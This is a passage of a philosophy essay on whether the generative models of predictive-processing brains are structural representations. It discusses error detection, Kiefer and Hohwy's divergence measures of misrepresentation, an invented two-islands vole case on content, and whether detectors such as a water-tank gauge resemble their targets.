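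Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops*, go further and deny that we should see generative models as accurate maps. A model might contain only regularities about how movement changes input, for example that the image of an object grows as you approach it. It could predict well and guide action without any variable for tigers. It would still resemble something, but its target, if it had one, would be the interaction between the creature's movements and its sensory input, not the animals around it. Dołęga, in *Moderate Predictive Processing*, therefore suggests that the two camps disagree about the contents of generative models rather than their function, and doubts that predictive processing is specific enough to settle the matter.

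A mathematical result supports the view that generative models work as maps. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the environment's state completely, which a secluded system can't do, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that assumption. So a creature that can reach many different goals, and not just the source of one chemical, can't rely on a few simple rules alone.

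But the proof recovers the model from the choices the agent makes when given different goals. It shows that the information is somewhere in the agent, not that the agent has parts whose relations match those in the world. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer imposes this model from outside, and it may be trivial. Gładziejewski needs a structure that the agent itself uses, and to find one we have to look inside the agent.

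## Errors that a secluded model can detect

Of the four features that Gładziejewski takes from maps, error detection seems the hardest for a secluded system to have, because any sign of a mistake has to arrive as more input.

### Why content needs the possibility of error

Calling a state right about its target means something only if the state could also be wrong. Theories that explain content by correlation have trouble allowing for error. Suppose that a state represents whatever reliably sets it off, and that a state labelled COW responds to cows and also to horses on dark nights. The response to a horse should count as a mistake, but according to the theory the state represents "cow or horse on a dark night", so it was right about the horse. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, the philosopher Mark Bickhard says it arises because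 a correlation can only hold or fail, while a theory of representation has to allow for three cases: a true representation, a false one and none at all.

Jerry Fodor's proposed solution is that COW represents cows because horses would never set it off if cows didn't, whereas cows would set it off even if horses never did. Bickhard responds with the example of a poison that mimics a neurotransmitter. The poison can trigger activity in a cell only because the transmitter can, and the transmitter would do so even if the poison couldn't, but the cell's response to the poison doesn't misrepresent anything.

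Even a successful repair would not satisfy Bickhard, who demands in *Interaction and Representation* that a system be able to detect its own errors. Otherwise it could not use them to correct its actions or to learn. Some theories hold that a frog's inner state misrepresents a pebble as a fly because evolution selected such states for their response to flies. An observer who knows this history can call the state wrong, but the frog can't consult that history to detect its error.

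In Bickhard's account, a representation begins as an expectation about the result of an action. The frog's state indicates that it can flick its tongue and that a certain internal state, such as having eaten, will follow. If that state doesn't follow, the expectation depended on a false assumption about the surroundings. The frog can detect this error without a separate view of the pebble, because the expected and actual results are both inside it.

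Bickhard also uses this demand to argue against resemblance. If the owner of the car with the slotted card wanted it to hit a wall instead of getting round the track, the same card would be wrong, though nothing in the car would have changed. The standard of correctness therefore comes from the owner. Gładziejewski's creature is less open to this objection because it expects to stay in states in which it can survive, and it registers an error when it leaves them.

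The demand that a system be able to detect its own representational errors may be too strong. *Error detection is not necessary for representation* argues that the demand is unmotivated and rules out representations that scientists posit to explain visual illusions. Two equal lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them, so the visual system apparently misrepresents them without detecting its mistake. One could reply that the person detects the mistake with a ruler, but then the content of a state of the visual system would depend on the person's ability to measure things. Gładziejewski doesn't have to take a side in this dispute because he treats his four features as jointly sufficient for representation, not as necessary for it.

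*Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* gives a more modest reason to care about error detection: if a system checks its representations for coherence, their truth or falsity can affect what the system does. But two representations can agree with each other while both are false.

### A wrong map and a wrong position

Someone using a map can go wrong because the map shows the streets incorrectly or because she is mistaken about where she is on it. Gładziejewski imagines someone with a perfect map of New York who thinks she is in Upper Manhattan when she is in Brooklyn.

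Both errors have counterparts in a generative model. A creature's model may fail to distinguish tigers from plush toys, or may get their priors, likelihoods or dynamics wrong. Or the model may be accurate, but a poor signal at dusk leads the creature to mistake a tiger for a toy. In either case, if the creature tries to hug the tiger, it will probably get a large prediction error, which shows that something is wrong but not which kind of error caused it.

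The creature can respond by keeping its model and choosing another hypothesis, or by changing the model. Gładziejewski suggests that these responses amount to recognizing one error or the other. The creature may still choose the wrong response, like someone who is lost and redraws an accurate map to fit what she sees. She ends up with a bad map and still doesn't know where she is.

More evidence can help her tell whether her starting point or her map is wrong. If she is in Brooklyn with a good map, the next five turnings will all fit some starting point on it, but if the map is badly out of date, they may fit none. Similarly, a creature has reason to change its hypothesis if another one removes the error, and to change its model if the error persists under every hypothesis the model contains. It could still go wrong, because an action can also fail when the system has miscalculated the mismatch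 between prediction and input. Gładziejewski therefore calls prediction error "only a fallible sign of misrepresentation".

Some wrong maps are also harder to correct than others. *More about Error* distinguishes errors that a scheme of representation forces on its users from errors that it doesn't. The Fahrenheit scale, for example, can't represent ratios of temperature, so 80 degrees is not twice as hot as 40. A model with a single variable for tigers and toys forces such an error, which the creature can avoid only by adding a variable. A wrong prior is easier to fix, because the same model could contain the right one.

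### Error by the model's lights and by the world's

Kiefer and Hohwy propose a way to measure misrepresentation. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For two distributions q and p over the same possibilities, it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(i) ln [q(i) / p(i)].

For each possibility, we take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities and weight it by the probability under q. The sum of these weighted logarithms is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) usually differ.

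Kiefer and Hohwy compare three distributions over hypotheses h about what caused some evidence e:

- **The recognition distribution, q(h),** contains the probabilities that the system currently gives the hypotheses.
- **The posterior, p(h|e),** contains the probabilities that follow from the system's own generative model and the evidence by Bayes' theorem.
- **The environment's distribution, c(h),** contains the actual probabilities of the causes. To be comparable with the posterior, it has to give the real proportions of the causes behind evidence of this kind.

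The internal error, KL(q(h)‖p(h|e)), measures how far the system's estimate differs from what its own model implies. The external error, KL(p(h|e)‖c(h)), measures how far what the model implies differs from the facts. An outside observer could in principle calculate the external error, but the system can't.

Imagine a listener who hears a muffled sound from a pasture at dusk and has to decide between a dog and a sheep (the numbers are invented). At first it gives each a probability of 0.5, but its model implies 0.8 for the dog and 0.2 for the sheep. The internal error is

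0.5 ln (0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln (0.5/0.2) ≈ −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22 nats.

The listener then revises its estimate to (0.8, 0.2), and the internal error falls to zero. But suppose that dogs in fact make only 30% of such sounds, so that c is (0.3, 0.7). The external error is

0.8 ln (0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln (0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.785 − 0.251 ≈ 0.53 nats.

The revision has made the listener's estimate worse, which shows that a system can move away from the truth by reasoning correctly with a bad enough model. The original estimate of (0.5, 0.5) diverged from c by about 0.09 nats, and the new one diverges from it by 0.53 nats.

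It may seem odd that a system could approach a posterior that it hasn't yet worked out. With two hypotheses, it could simply apply Bayes' theorem. With 30 causes that may each be present or absent, it would have to add up more than a billion combinations. Kiefer and Hohwy describe a standard way round this, called variational inference. The system calculates

L = Σ q(h) ln [p(e,h) / q(h)],

where p(e,h) is the probability, under its model, of the hypothesis and the evidence together. The internal error and L always add up to ln p(e), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the evidence. Since the evidence is fixed, raising L by some amount lowers the internal error by the same amount.

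In the listener's model, a dog has a prior probability of 0.4 and makes the sound with probability 0.3, so p(e,h) is 0.12 for the dog. A sheep has a prior probability of 0.6 and makes the sound with probability 0.05, so p(e,h) is 0.03 for the sheep. The total probability of the sound is 0.15, and its logarithm is about −1.90. With the estimate (0.5, 0.5), L is about −2.12, which is below that logarithm by the internal error of 0.22. As the estimate moves to (0.8, 0.2), L rises to −1.90.

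This largely meets Bickhard's demand, since the listener needs only its own estimates and model to tell which of two estimates is better. It can't tell from L alone how much internal error remains, because that would require p(e), the sum it was trying to avoid computing.

The two measures don't correspond neatly to Gładziejewski's two errors. A wrong map shows up as external error. Internal error is more like a mistake in working out one's position from the map and the landmarks, but a position can be wrong without such a mistake, and then it may not show up in either measure. If dogs did make 80% of such sounds, both measures would be zero for a listener that estimated (0.8, 0.2), but the listener would still be wrong one time in five if it acted on the dog hypothesis. Kiefer and Hohwy accept this and hope only for a model that gives the true causes a high probability most of the time.

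### Can learning close the gap?

Kiefer and Hohwy considered an older measure that does involve the environment. Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), in *Optimal Perceptual Inference*, describe a network with visible units, whose states the environment determines, and hidden units, which the network can use to model regularities in the input. They compare how often each pattern V occurs on the visible units when the environment drives them, P(V), with how often it occurs when the network runs freely, P′(V). Their measure is

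G = Σ P(V) ln [P(V) / P′(V)].

Hinton and Sejnowski say that a network has a perfect model of the environment if the two distributions are the same, which makes G zero. Kiefer and Hohwy reject G as a measure of misrepresentation because it depends only on the states at the sensory edge. Two very different networks of causes can produce the same distribution of input, as in the two models of the growls in the thicket, and G would be the same for both.

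To see what this means for the external error, we can fill in how the sounds in the pasture really come about:

| | Listener's model | Pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Dog makes the sound | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.045 |
| Sheep makes the sound | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.75 × 0.14 = 0.105 |
| Probability of the sound | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share of sounds made by dogs | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The model predicts the sound exactly as often as it occurs. If the listener receives no other evidence, G is zero, but the external error is still 0.53.

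Internal error would not expose the problem either, because it is zero for any model, however absurd, if the system has worked out exactly what the model implies. In the long run, a system that maximizes L reduces both internal error and G. Averaged over the evidence the world supplies, −L equals the average internal error plus G plus a constant that reflects how unpredictable the evidence is. External error isn't part of this sum, so once the listener has brought internal error and G to zero, it has no signal left to learn from, even though it is wrong about the animals.

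Kiefer and Hohwy think that in real cases the chance that another structure of causes would generate the same input is "negligible". Because the world produces the input, it in effect supervises the learning, so internal error is very likely to track external error over time.

Their confidence is reasonable if the evidence is rich enough, as it was after a listener tethered a deer in the thicket. If the listener at the pasture walks to the fence whenever it hears the sound, it expects to see a dog on eight of every ten trips but sees one on only three, so G is no longer zero and the listener can correct its model. But it gets this evidence because it can see and walk, not because it minimizes prediction error.

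Kiefer and Hohwy also apply their account to ignorance. They argue that a listener with a single "dog-or-sheep" hypothesis misrepresents the world and isn't merely ignorant of the difference between the animals, even though a dimly seen sheep fits this hypothesis about as well as it fits "sheep". Suppose dogs and sheep are equally common, with dogs about 50 cm tall and sheep about 80 cm. If the single hypothesis predicts heights with one bell curve, the curve will peak at 65 cm, a height that hardly any of the animals has. The listener will therefore make larger errors on average than one with separate hypotheses for dogs and sheep.

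This offers an answer to one form of the disjunction problem. A model that lumps dogs and sheep together represents the world as simpler than it is, even though it is true that a sheep is either a dog or a sheep. However, the argument depends on how the model makes its predictions. A single hypothesis that could predict two peaks in the distribution of heights would get the heights right, but it would still be wrong about anything that depends on height and species together, such as whether the taller animals bark.

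### What the divergence leaves out

Kirchhoff and Robertson (2018), in *Enactivism and predictive processing*, deny that the Kullback–Leibler divergence can measure misrepresentation. They point out that it is a measure of information, also known as relative entropy, and argue that further steps show it to be the same as covariance. But two things can vary together without either representing the other, as the trigger and firing pin of a gun do. Kirchhoff and Robertson conclude that the divergence doesn't give a predictive system representational content. (As part of a wider enactivist case, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston also reject the properties that structural representationalists ascribe to generative models.)

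Some philosophers base content on statistical dependence. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental* describes Usher's proposal that a state represents something only if it carries more information about that thing than about anything else. Gładziejewski can't easily adopt this solution, because he has argued that a generative model is more than a set of detectors.

A better reply is that Kirchhoff and Robertson conflate two comparisons. The mutual information of two variables is indeed a relative entropy, namely the divergence between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent (Gray, 2026, *Errata & Comments*). Kiefer and Hohwy instead compare two sets of probabilities for the same hypotheses, and the two comparisons can give very different results.

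Suppose a creature's "dog" state is active exactly when a sheep is present, and its "sheep" state exactly when a dog is. If the animals are equally common, the states carry ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information about them, the most they could carry. Although the states covary perfectly with the animals, they always misrepresent them, and because the creature is certain of the wrong answer every time, its external error is infinite.

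The reply refutes the argument but not its conclusion, because the example depends on the labels. If we call the first state "sheep" and the second "dog", the same creature is right every time and its external error is zero. The formula doesn't determine which labels are correct. We can also calculate the divergence between a loaded die and a fair one, although neither die represents the other. To measure how wrong a model is about dogs, we must first pair one of its variables with dogs.

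Kiefer and Hohwy assume such a pairing. On their account, a model misrepresents the world when the two differ but are still similar enough for that similarity to ground the model's content. They add in a footnote that if every model represented only the hypothetical world that matched it exactly, no model could misrepresent anything. Their mathematics shows how a secluded system can improve its estimates by the standard of its own model, and exactly how far that model can still be from the truth. It doesn't explain why the listener's 0.8 is a probability of dogs rather than of something else. Kiefer and Hohwy try to explain that by the role each hypothesis plays in the whole model.

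## What fixes content from inside the boundary

Kiefer and Hohwy hold that the listener's 0.8 is a probability of dogs because of the "dog" hypothesis's place in the listener's model. This answer is internalist, because it makes content depend only on what is inside the boundary. An externalist answer makes content depend also on the system's surroundings or past. Shea's account of exploited resemblance is externalist, because a resemblance counts only if the matching things outside matter to the system's tasks. Gładziejewski's argument therefore seems to make content depend on an environment, while seclusion suggests that a brain's states would have the same content whatever lay beyond its senses.

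Seclusion is compatible with externalism about content, the view that content depends partly on things outside the boundary. Hohwy's boundary limits what a brain can find out, but a thought can be about something the thinker can't check. Someone who gets anonymous letters may form false beliefs about their author, and those beliefs are still about the author.

### Two islands

An invented example shows how the possible answers differ. On Stoat Island, stoats hunt voles at night while crickets sing. A stoat is near a given burrow one night in five. The crickets fall silent with probability 0.9 if a stoat is near and 0.1 if not. A vole's model contains a variable, H, with the same prior and likelihoods. When the crickets fall silent, the model gives H a probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, and the vole stays in its burrow.

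Quoll Island has no stoats or crickets. Quolls, which are small marsupial hunters, prey on the voles there, and the insects that sing are katydids. Suppose that a vole could never tell a quoll from a stoat or a katydid from a cricket, and that all the probabilities are the same. A vole raised on Quoll Island will end up with the same model. (The case is a relative of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemistry.)

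H could represent stoats, quolls, both, or just whatever has this place in the pattern. Suppose someone carries a sleeping vole from Stoat Island to Quoll Island. That night a quoll comes near, the katydids fall silent and the vole infers H. The vole is wrong if H represents stoats, but right if H represents anything that fits the pattern.

### Content from a place in the model

A dot on a map stands for the town of Burley because the map as a whole resembles the district and the dot's position on the map corresponds to Burley's position in the district. The dot on its own doesn't resemble the town. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that structural representation implies holism, the view that we can't settle the content of one part of a model without settling the content of the others.

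This brings Kiefer and Hohwy close to functional-role theories, on which a state's content depends on what leads to it and what it leads to. The relevant inferences include the one from "It's raining" to "The street is wet". A system that makes many such inferences tracks regularities in the world, so the pattern of its inferences will resemble the pattern of causes outside. In the vole, H has its content because it makes silence likely, leads to hiding and has a low prior. H also covaries with stoats, but they treat this as a clue to its content, not the source of it.

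Holism has a well-known problem. If the vole learns that stoats avoid wet grass, H gets a new connection, and a strict holist has to say that H's content has changed. Kiefer and Hohwy can make this problem less severe because resemblance comes in degrees. In their view, a model represents the world rather indefinitely at first and more determinately as it learns.

Kiefer and Hohwy's case for internalism starts from imagination. People can plan a route through a city that doesn't exist, and no interaction with that city can explain what the plan is about. They argue that if structural representations underlie thought in general, those representations must first of all stand for hypothetical worlds. Representing the actual world is a special case, which arises when a system uses its model to perceive and act, so that the model can prove accurate or inaccurate. They call this a "decidedly Kantian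 reading", but accept that no representation would develop without real sources of input.

The argument shows that a whole model can represent something its owner has never encountered, but not that the model's parts get their content in the same way. An externalist can say that the planner's ideas of streets and bridges come from real streets and bridges, and that imagination rearranges those ideas. Kiefer and Hohwy reject the claim that all imagining is really about one's physical surroundings, but the externalist doesn't need that claim.

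On the internalist view, H has the same content on both islands. The model stands for any world with this causal pattern, and the vole that someone moved is right about the quoll. It is hard to explain on this view how a vole could ever be wrong. Suppose one vole on Stoat Island has a prior of 0.05 for H instead of 0.2. When the crickets fall silent, it gives H a probability of only 0.32 and goes out to feed. We want to call its model wrong about Stoat Island, but the same model is exactly right about a hypothetical island where hunters come near on one night in twenty.

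Kiefer and Hohwy see the difficulty, and add that a model that could never misrepresent anything arguably wouldn't represent anything either. They propose comparing the model with an independent standard, which could be the actual world or one that a story describes. Resemblance can't be what makes Stoat Island the standard for this vole, because the hypothetical island resembles the model more closely. Kiefer and Hohwy have to answer that Stoat Island is the standard because the vole perceives and acts on it. In that case, the inside of the vole fixes how its model portrays things, but the vole's connection to an environment fixes which things the model portrays, so the account is partly externalist.

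Kiefer (2014) had already suggested a division of labour in *Chapter 8*, which discusses a chapter of Hohwy's book *The Predictive Mind*. In that chapter, Hohwy combines causes with descriptions, and says the perceptual hierarchy builds up a detailed description meant to fit just one object or event. But a description in general terms can't tell the islands apart, however long it is. "The night hunter that silences the singers" fits stoats and quolls equally well. Adding "the one that is causing this silence" would single out the quoll, but only by bringing in a cause.

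Using causes to fix content raises a separate problem, which Kiefer takes from the philosopher Chris Eliasmith. Every link in a causal chain adds noise, so a brain state carries more information about nearby causes than about distant ones. H should then represent activity in the vole's auditory nerve rather than a stoat. Hohwy replied that signals in the nerve change from moment to moment, whereas a variable deep in the hierarchy changes slowly and may covary best with a distant cause that also changes slowly. A model that placed the cause nearer or farther away would make larger errors in the long run.

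If that is right, we can tell how far out to look for what H represents, but not on which island. Kiefer proposes that outer causes help fix content over time, by explaining how states arise and persist, while inferential roles distinguish one content from another at any given time. On the two islands, the voles' states have the same inferential roles but different causes, so the proposal supports both answers. Hohwy called it "intriguing" but did not take it further.

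### Numbers before animals

A cash register adds 1 and 1 to get 2 whether the customer is buying an apple and a pear or two pencils. Egan, who gives this example, calls the numbers the register's mathematical content and the prices of particular goods its cognitive content. The mathematical description is "environment neutral", so it can apply to different tasks. A sailor who knows the vectors from home port to the ship and to a buried treasure can subtract the first from the second to find the course to the treasure. A brain can do the same subtraction to move a hand to a cup.

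Wiese, in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, applies this distinction to Gładziejewski's account. The states of a predictive brain first of all stand for values in a calculation: estimates, predictions, prediction errors and precisions. These values needn't be probabilities. The listener who moved an estimate from 10 degrees to 14 used only two directions and two precisions, yet the result agreed with Bayes' theorem. Wiese therefore corrects Gładziejewski, who had included likelihoods and priors among the things a model encodes. The theory itself requires only functions that relate hidden causes to each other and to the input, and those functions can resemble how the world works.

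The two voles perform the same calculation, so their states have the same mathematical content. Wiese also claims that mathematical content limits the cognitive content we can ascribe. We can't say that the register doubles the price of the first item, even though doubling gives the right total for two items at the same price. Nor can we say that H represents something that makes crickets sing. A richer model leaves fewer possibilities. Wiese thinks a sufficiently complex and specific one might even let us derive the cognitive content, though current models are far too general for that.

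The islands limit this hope because they match in every respect that affects a vole, so the model would fit both however much detail we added. Wiese can accept this, having left open whether something besides the mathematics fixes cognitive content. In *Moderate Predictive Processing*, Dołęga raises the related objection that the mathematics may help us find which physical states carry out a calculation, but not which features of the environment those states correspond to.

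Egan thinks there is nothing further to find. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, which summarizes her 2025 book, she holds that calling a neural state a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about, and that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. On her view, we ascribe content for practical purposes. A biologist on Stoat Island would label H "stoat" and a biologist on Quoll Island would label it "quoll", and neither would be mistaken about voles.

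*Deflating Mental Representation* has drawn replies. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, presents Egan's position as an alternative to both realism about content and treating content as a fiction. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that the position is stable, because Egan is a realist about the vehicles and a pragmatist about what they represent. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues against Egan that content is explanatory in some areas of neuroscience, not just a helpful gloss on the mathematics.

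The island example partly supports both sides. The calculation and the silence explain why a vole stays in its burrow tonight, and mentioning stoats adds nothing to that explanation. To explain why hiding keeps voles alive on Stoat Island, we have to mention stoats. But Egan can mention them as part of the vole's surroundings without saying that H is about them.

### Too many candidates

Dołęga's argument that the framework leaves content undetermined works even without a second island. In a model with several levels, each level predicts the activity of the one below and receives signals only from its neighbours. H might therefore represent stoats, or only the state of the level below it. (A similar doubt arises about text-trained models, whose states might match patterns in text rather than the world.) Defenders can answer that the chain of predictions ends at the senses, so every level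 helps to predict input from outside. Dołęga replies that this doesn't determine which outside thing a given level represents, and that resemblance is too weak to do so.

Some variables, such as Dołęga's examples of tastiness and attractiveness, also depend on the organism as much as on the world. H could be like this and represent danger to voles. It would then have the same content on both islands, and the vole that someone moved would make no mistake. A variable might also match nothing. If two things regularly occur together, a model may represent them as effects of a common cause that doesn't exist and still predict well until conditions change.

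Dołęga concludes that something must supplement resemblance to fix content, perhaps a state's biological function or its contribution to successful action. Some philosophers go further and conclude that generative models lack content, because they deny that any natural relation could supply it. Action can rule out some candidates, since a vole that hides from H isn't treating it as food. But hiding works equally well against stoats and quolls, and some states guide perception without affecting any action directly.

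### Adding a history

Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, take up the suggestion about function. They accept that models get their content from resemblance, but for the signals that pass between levels they use the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account, which explains content by a history of selection. A rat that gets food after pressing a lever presses it more often. Learning preserved the rat's disposition because it led to lever-pressing, so lever-pressing is the disposition's function. Evolution can give things functions in the same way.

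A signal gets its content from the way it helps a receiver succeed. The receiver has the function of producing some effect, but its success depends on a condition it can't observe. A sender produces a signal, and the receiver adjusts its behaviour in response. If the receiver does better with the signal than without it, the explanation must involve a relation between the signal and the condition, and the signal represents that condition.

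In a generative model, higher levels send predictions down and lower levels send errors up. A level farther from the senses can still inform one that is closer. Pain and Mann compare it to an analyst who never leaves the house but combines letters from many forgetful servants, and can eventually tell any one of them something new. Because an error signal represents how far a prediction was off, one could object that the model's content depends on signals about its own predictions. Pain and Mann answer that the content comes from resemblance, which may begin with a rough innate structure, and that error signals only keep the model accurate.

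That answer creates a problem in the island case. The vole's history suggests that its signals are about stoats, because stoats made those signals useful. But the model gets its content from resemblance, and it resembles both islands. When the vole wakes on Quoll Island, its model is accurate but the prediction it derives from that model is false, even though it made no error in deriving it. A vole that formed by chance an hour ago would be an even stranger case, because its model would have content but send signals that had none.

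Pain and Mann acknowledge that a pluralist may inherit the problems of both theories, but they defend pluralism by pointing to the variety of explanations in cognitive science. In one experiment they describe, monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and could decline to answer in return for a guaranteed reward, about 80% of what a correct judgement earned. They declined more often when the task was harder. Researchers explain this by appealing to signals that learning has tied to rewards, which suits Millikan's theory better than resemblance. That is a good reason to use both notions of content, but it doesn't tell us what to say when the two give different answers about the same animal.

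The simplest repair is to have history determine the model's target as well. The vole's model would then be about Stoat Island because it developed there and helped voles survive there, and its structure would determine how it represents the island. The vole with the prior of 0.05 would be wrong about its own home rather than right about a hypothetical one. Shea's account, which also uses history to define success, suggests a similar answer.

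History may not yield a single content, though. Stoats shaped the voles' signals, but so did hunters of voles, since every stoat near a burrow was one. The vole is wrong on Quoll Island if H represents stoats, but right if H represents hunters of voles. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner finds that theories that look back to evolution or learning persistently struggle to give a state a definite content while leaving room for error. His own theory, designed for predictive processing, looks forward instead. But if content depended only on the errors a vole could go on to correct, the move would make no difference, because nothing on Quoll Island would ever surprise the vole.

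Another worry is that a difference in content that comes only from history has no effect on behaviour. The vole from Stoat Island and its neighbour on Quoll Island hide at the same moment for the same inner reasons, even if one has a false representation and the other a true one. Bernache (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, raises a problem of this general kind for theories that fix content by a state's outputs. An externalist can reply that content explains why voles on Stoat Island have a state like H at all, rather than how they behave tonight, and that this explanation depends on the stoats and not the quolls.

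## Objections about detectors and physical vehicles

The question of whether H represents stoats or quolls arises only if the vole really contains such a state, within a model that resembles the island. One objection to this assumption is that a state like H doesn't differ in kind from the frog's bug detector, which Ramsey refused to call a representation. Another is that nobody has found anything physical in a predictive brain with the structure of a generative model.

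### How detectors resemble their targets

Gładziejewski's argument relies on a contrast between maps, which resemble their targets, and detectors, which only respond to them. Alex Morgan argued in 2014 that detectors resemble their targets too. Each height of the mercury in a thermometer corresponds to one temperature, and a greater height always corresponds to a higher temperature, so the thermometer satisfies O'Brien and Opie's definition. Nirshberg and Shapiro concluded in 2020 that detectors and structural representations differ in degree rather than in kind.

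A sensor with only two states has no such order, but Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* describes another resemblance that it does have. The infrared sensor of a garage door switches on when something is in the doorway. If a car is there at 8:00, nothing from 8:01 to 8:59 and a bicycle at 9:00, a working sensor is on, off and on at the same times. Its states follow one another just as the doorway's do. A sensor that didn't match the doorway in this way wouldn't be detecting anything, so every working detector resembles its target at least in its timing.

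Facchin used this point against Gładziejewski in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021). He argued that every detector resembles its target and works only because of that resemblance. He added that some detectors can also operate while detached from their targets and allow a system to discover errors, so they have all four of the features that Gładziejewski takes from maps. Since detectors are only causal intermediaries, Facchin concluded that those features aren't enough to make something a representation.

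### A gauge with all four features

Such a detector can be simple. In an invented example, a rooftop water tank holds 10 units, and its inlet lets in one unit a minute. A float sets a gauge to a number from 0 to 10. Every evening a controller subtracts the reading from 10 and opens the inlet for that many minutes.

The readings resemble the water levels, since they have the same order and the same spacing. They also guide action, since the controller uses them to add water and adds the right amount only because the spacing matches. To save power, the float switches off at noon and the gauge keeps its last reading, so in the evening the controller works from a stored number without any signal from the water. The system can also detect errors. If the float sticks at 4 when the water is at 7, the controller opens the inlet for 6 minutes, but water reaches the overflow pipe after only 3 minutes.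 A sensor in the pipe then closes the inlet, and the controller corrects the gauge by 3.

Facchin has reasons not to simply count such devices as representations. On a definition he takes from Dretske, a state indicates a condition if the condition is more probable given that state than in general. The metal strip in a thermostat and the light-sensitive cell in a smoke alarm both indicate something in this sense, and both have the function of doing so, as Dretske required. If that were enough for representation, almost anything designed to respond reliably to its surroundings would represent them, and representation would no longer be distinctive of minds.

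These are good reasons not to count all detectors as representations, but Facchin holds that only some detectors have all four features. A gun's firing pin doesn't, because it can't do its job while detached from the trigger. To refute Gładziejewski, Facchin needs a device that has the four features and clearly represents nothing, and the tank gauge isn't a clear case. The controller uses it much as a driver uses a fuel gauge, which Ramsey accepted as a representation, and can find out that the reading is wrong. Someone with no prior view about detectors could reasonably conclude that a few of the better-equipped ones are representations.

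Accepting the gauge as a structural representation makes the notion broader than many of its defenders wanted, while rejecting it means finding a fifth condition. Artiga (2026) points out in *Understanding Structural Representations* that philosophers want to use the notion both to convince skeptics that some explanations of cognition really need representations and to stop the word "representation" from applying to trivial cases. Artiga doubts that any interpretation of the notion can achieve this.

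### Does the degree of resemblance matter?

Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski defended the distinction between maps and detectors in 2017. They used an account of causation on which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. On this account, how closely a map resembles a city can be a cause of its user's success, since the more streets someone redraws in the wrong places, the more often the user gets lost. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski denied that resemblance plays this role in a detector, which succeeds because its states reliably correlate with its target.

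We can try the same intervention on the tank. Suppose a fault swaps the readings for levels 3 and 8. When the water is at 3, the gauge shows 8, so the controller adds 2 units and leaves the tank half full. When the water is at 8, the gauge shows 3 and the tank overflows. Swapping another pair of readings would cause errors at two more levels. So the degree of resemblance also makes a causal difference to this detector's success.

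Swapping the readings changes their order but not how much information they carry about the water, because each level still has its own reading. An engineer could therefore replace the subtraction with a list that gives a filling time for each reading. If she then swaps the entries for 3 and 8, the tank fills properly again, even though the readings are still out of order. This second controller relies only on the link between each reading and one level, so it does not use the resemblance.

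Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's test therefore finds a real difference, the one Shea found between using relations among states and using each state by itself. But it separates the controller that subtracts from the controller with the list, and since both use the same gauge, it doesn't separate detectors from maps.

Facchin has since withdrawn, for a different reason, his claim that some detectors have all four features. He now says that a map is a single vehicle whose parts are all present at once and match the parts of its target. The gauge shows one number at a time, and a reading of 4 has no parts to match with anything in the tank. The resemblance holds only between the readings the gauge could show and the levels the water could reach. Facchin calls this a structural space rather than a structural map, and thinks that both sides in the dispute kept switching between the two without noticing.

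An array of detectors seems to get around this. If tanks on five roofs have their gauges side by side on one panel, the panel has five parts, all present at once, and the differences between their readings match the differences between the water levels. If a controller compares the gauges to decide which tank should supply which, the panel works like a map, even though it consists entirely of detectors.

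The panel's gauges aren't linked to each other, however, because each one reads only its own tank. If a pipe connects the first two tanks so that they always settle at the same level, nothing in the panel corresponds to the pipe. If the wire to the second gauge is cut, the panel can't supply the missing number. A generative model would contain a dependency that corresponds to the pipe, so it could infer the second level from the first. Gładziejewski relied on this kind of difference when he said that the world merely corrects a model's hypotheses. This difference distinguishes a model from a set of detectors better than his four features do, and an experimenter can test for it by cutting off one input and checking whether the system fills in the right value.

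### Graphs and physical things

This defence assumes that the dependencies are physically present in the system, which Facchin questions in his other objection from 2021. Gładziejewski had treated a generative model as a Bayesian network, a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it. A graph with arrows from "tiger" to "stripes" and "roar" resembles the situation it describes because whoever draws it puts the arrows where the dependencies are. But a graph is a mathematical object, and a vehicle has to be physical. A mathematical object also can't make a creature back away from a tiger, so the creature can't exploit its resemblance to the world.

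The gap matters because a physical system can store a graph without having its shape. Facchin's hard drive, for example, encodes several drafts of his paper without being a draft itself. Ordinary computers can run generative models by manipulating arbitrary symbols, so we can't infer from a model's usefulness that the machine running it is laid out like the world. Facchin claims that nobody has justified saying that generative models are structural representations, not that they can't be, and he examines several ways someone might justify it.

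The first option is to find the graph in the brain's wiring. If the wiring resembles the graph and the graph resembles the world, then the wiring resembles the world. Neuroscientists have matched graphs from predictive processing to circuits in the cortex. Facchin replies that those graphs show how predictions and errors travel between levels, not how tigers produce roars. The graphs would be the same for an animal that had never lived near a tiger. He accepts that a graph of some particular part of the world would work, but knows of none that anyone has matched to the cortex.

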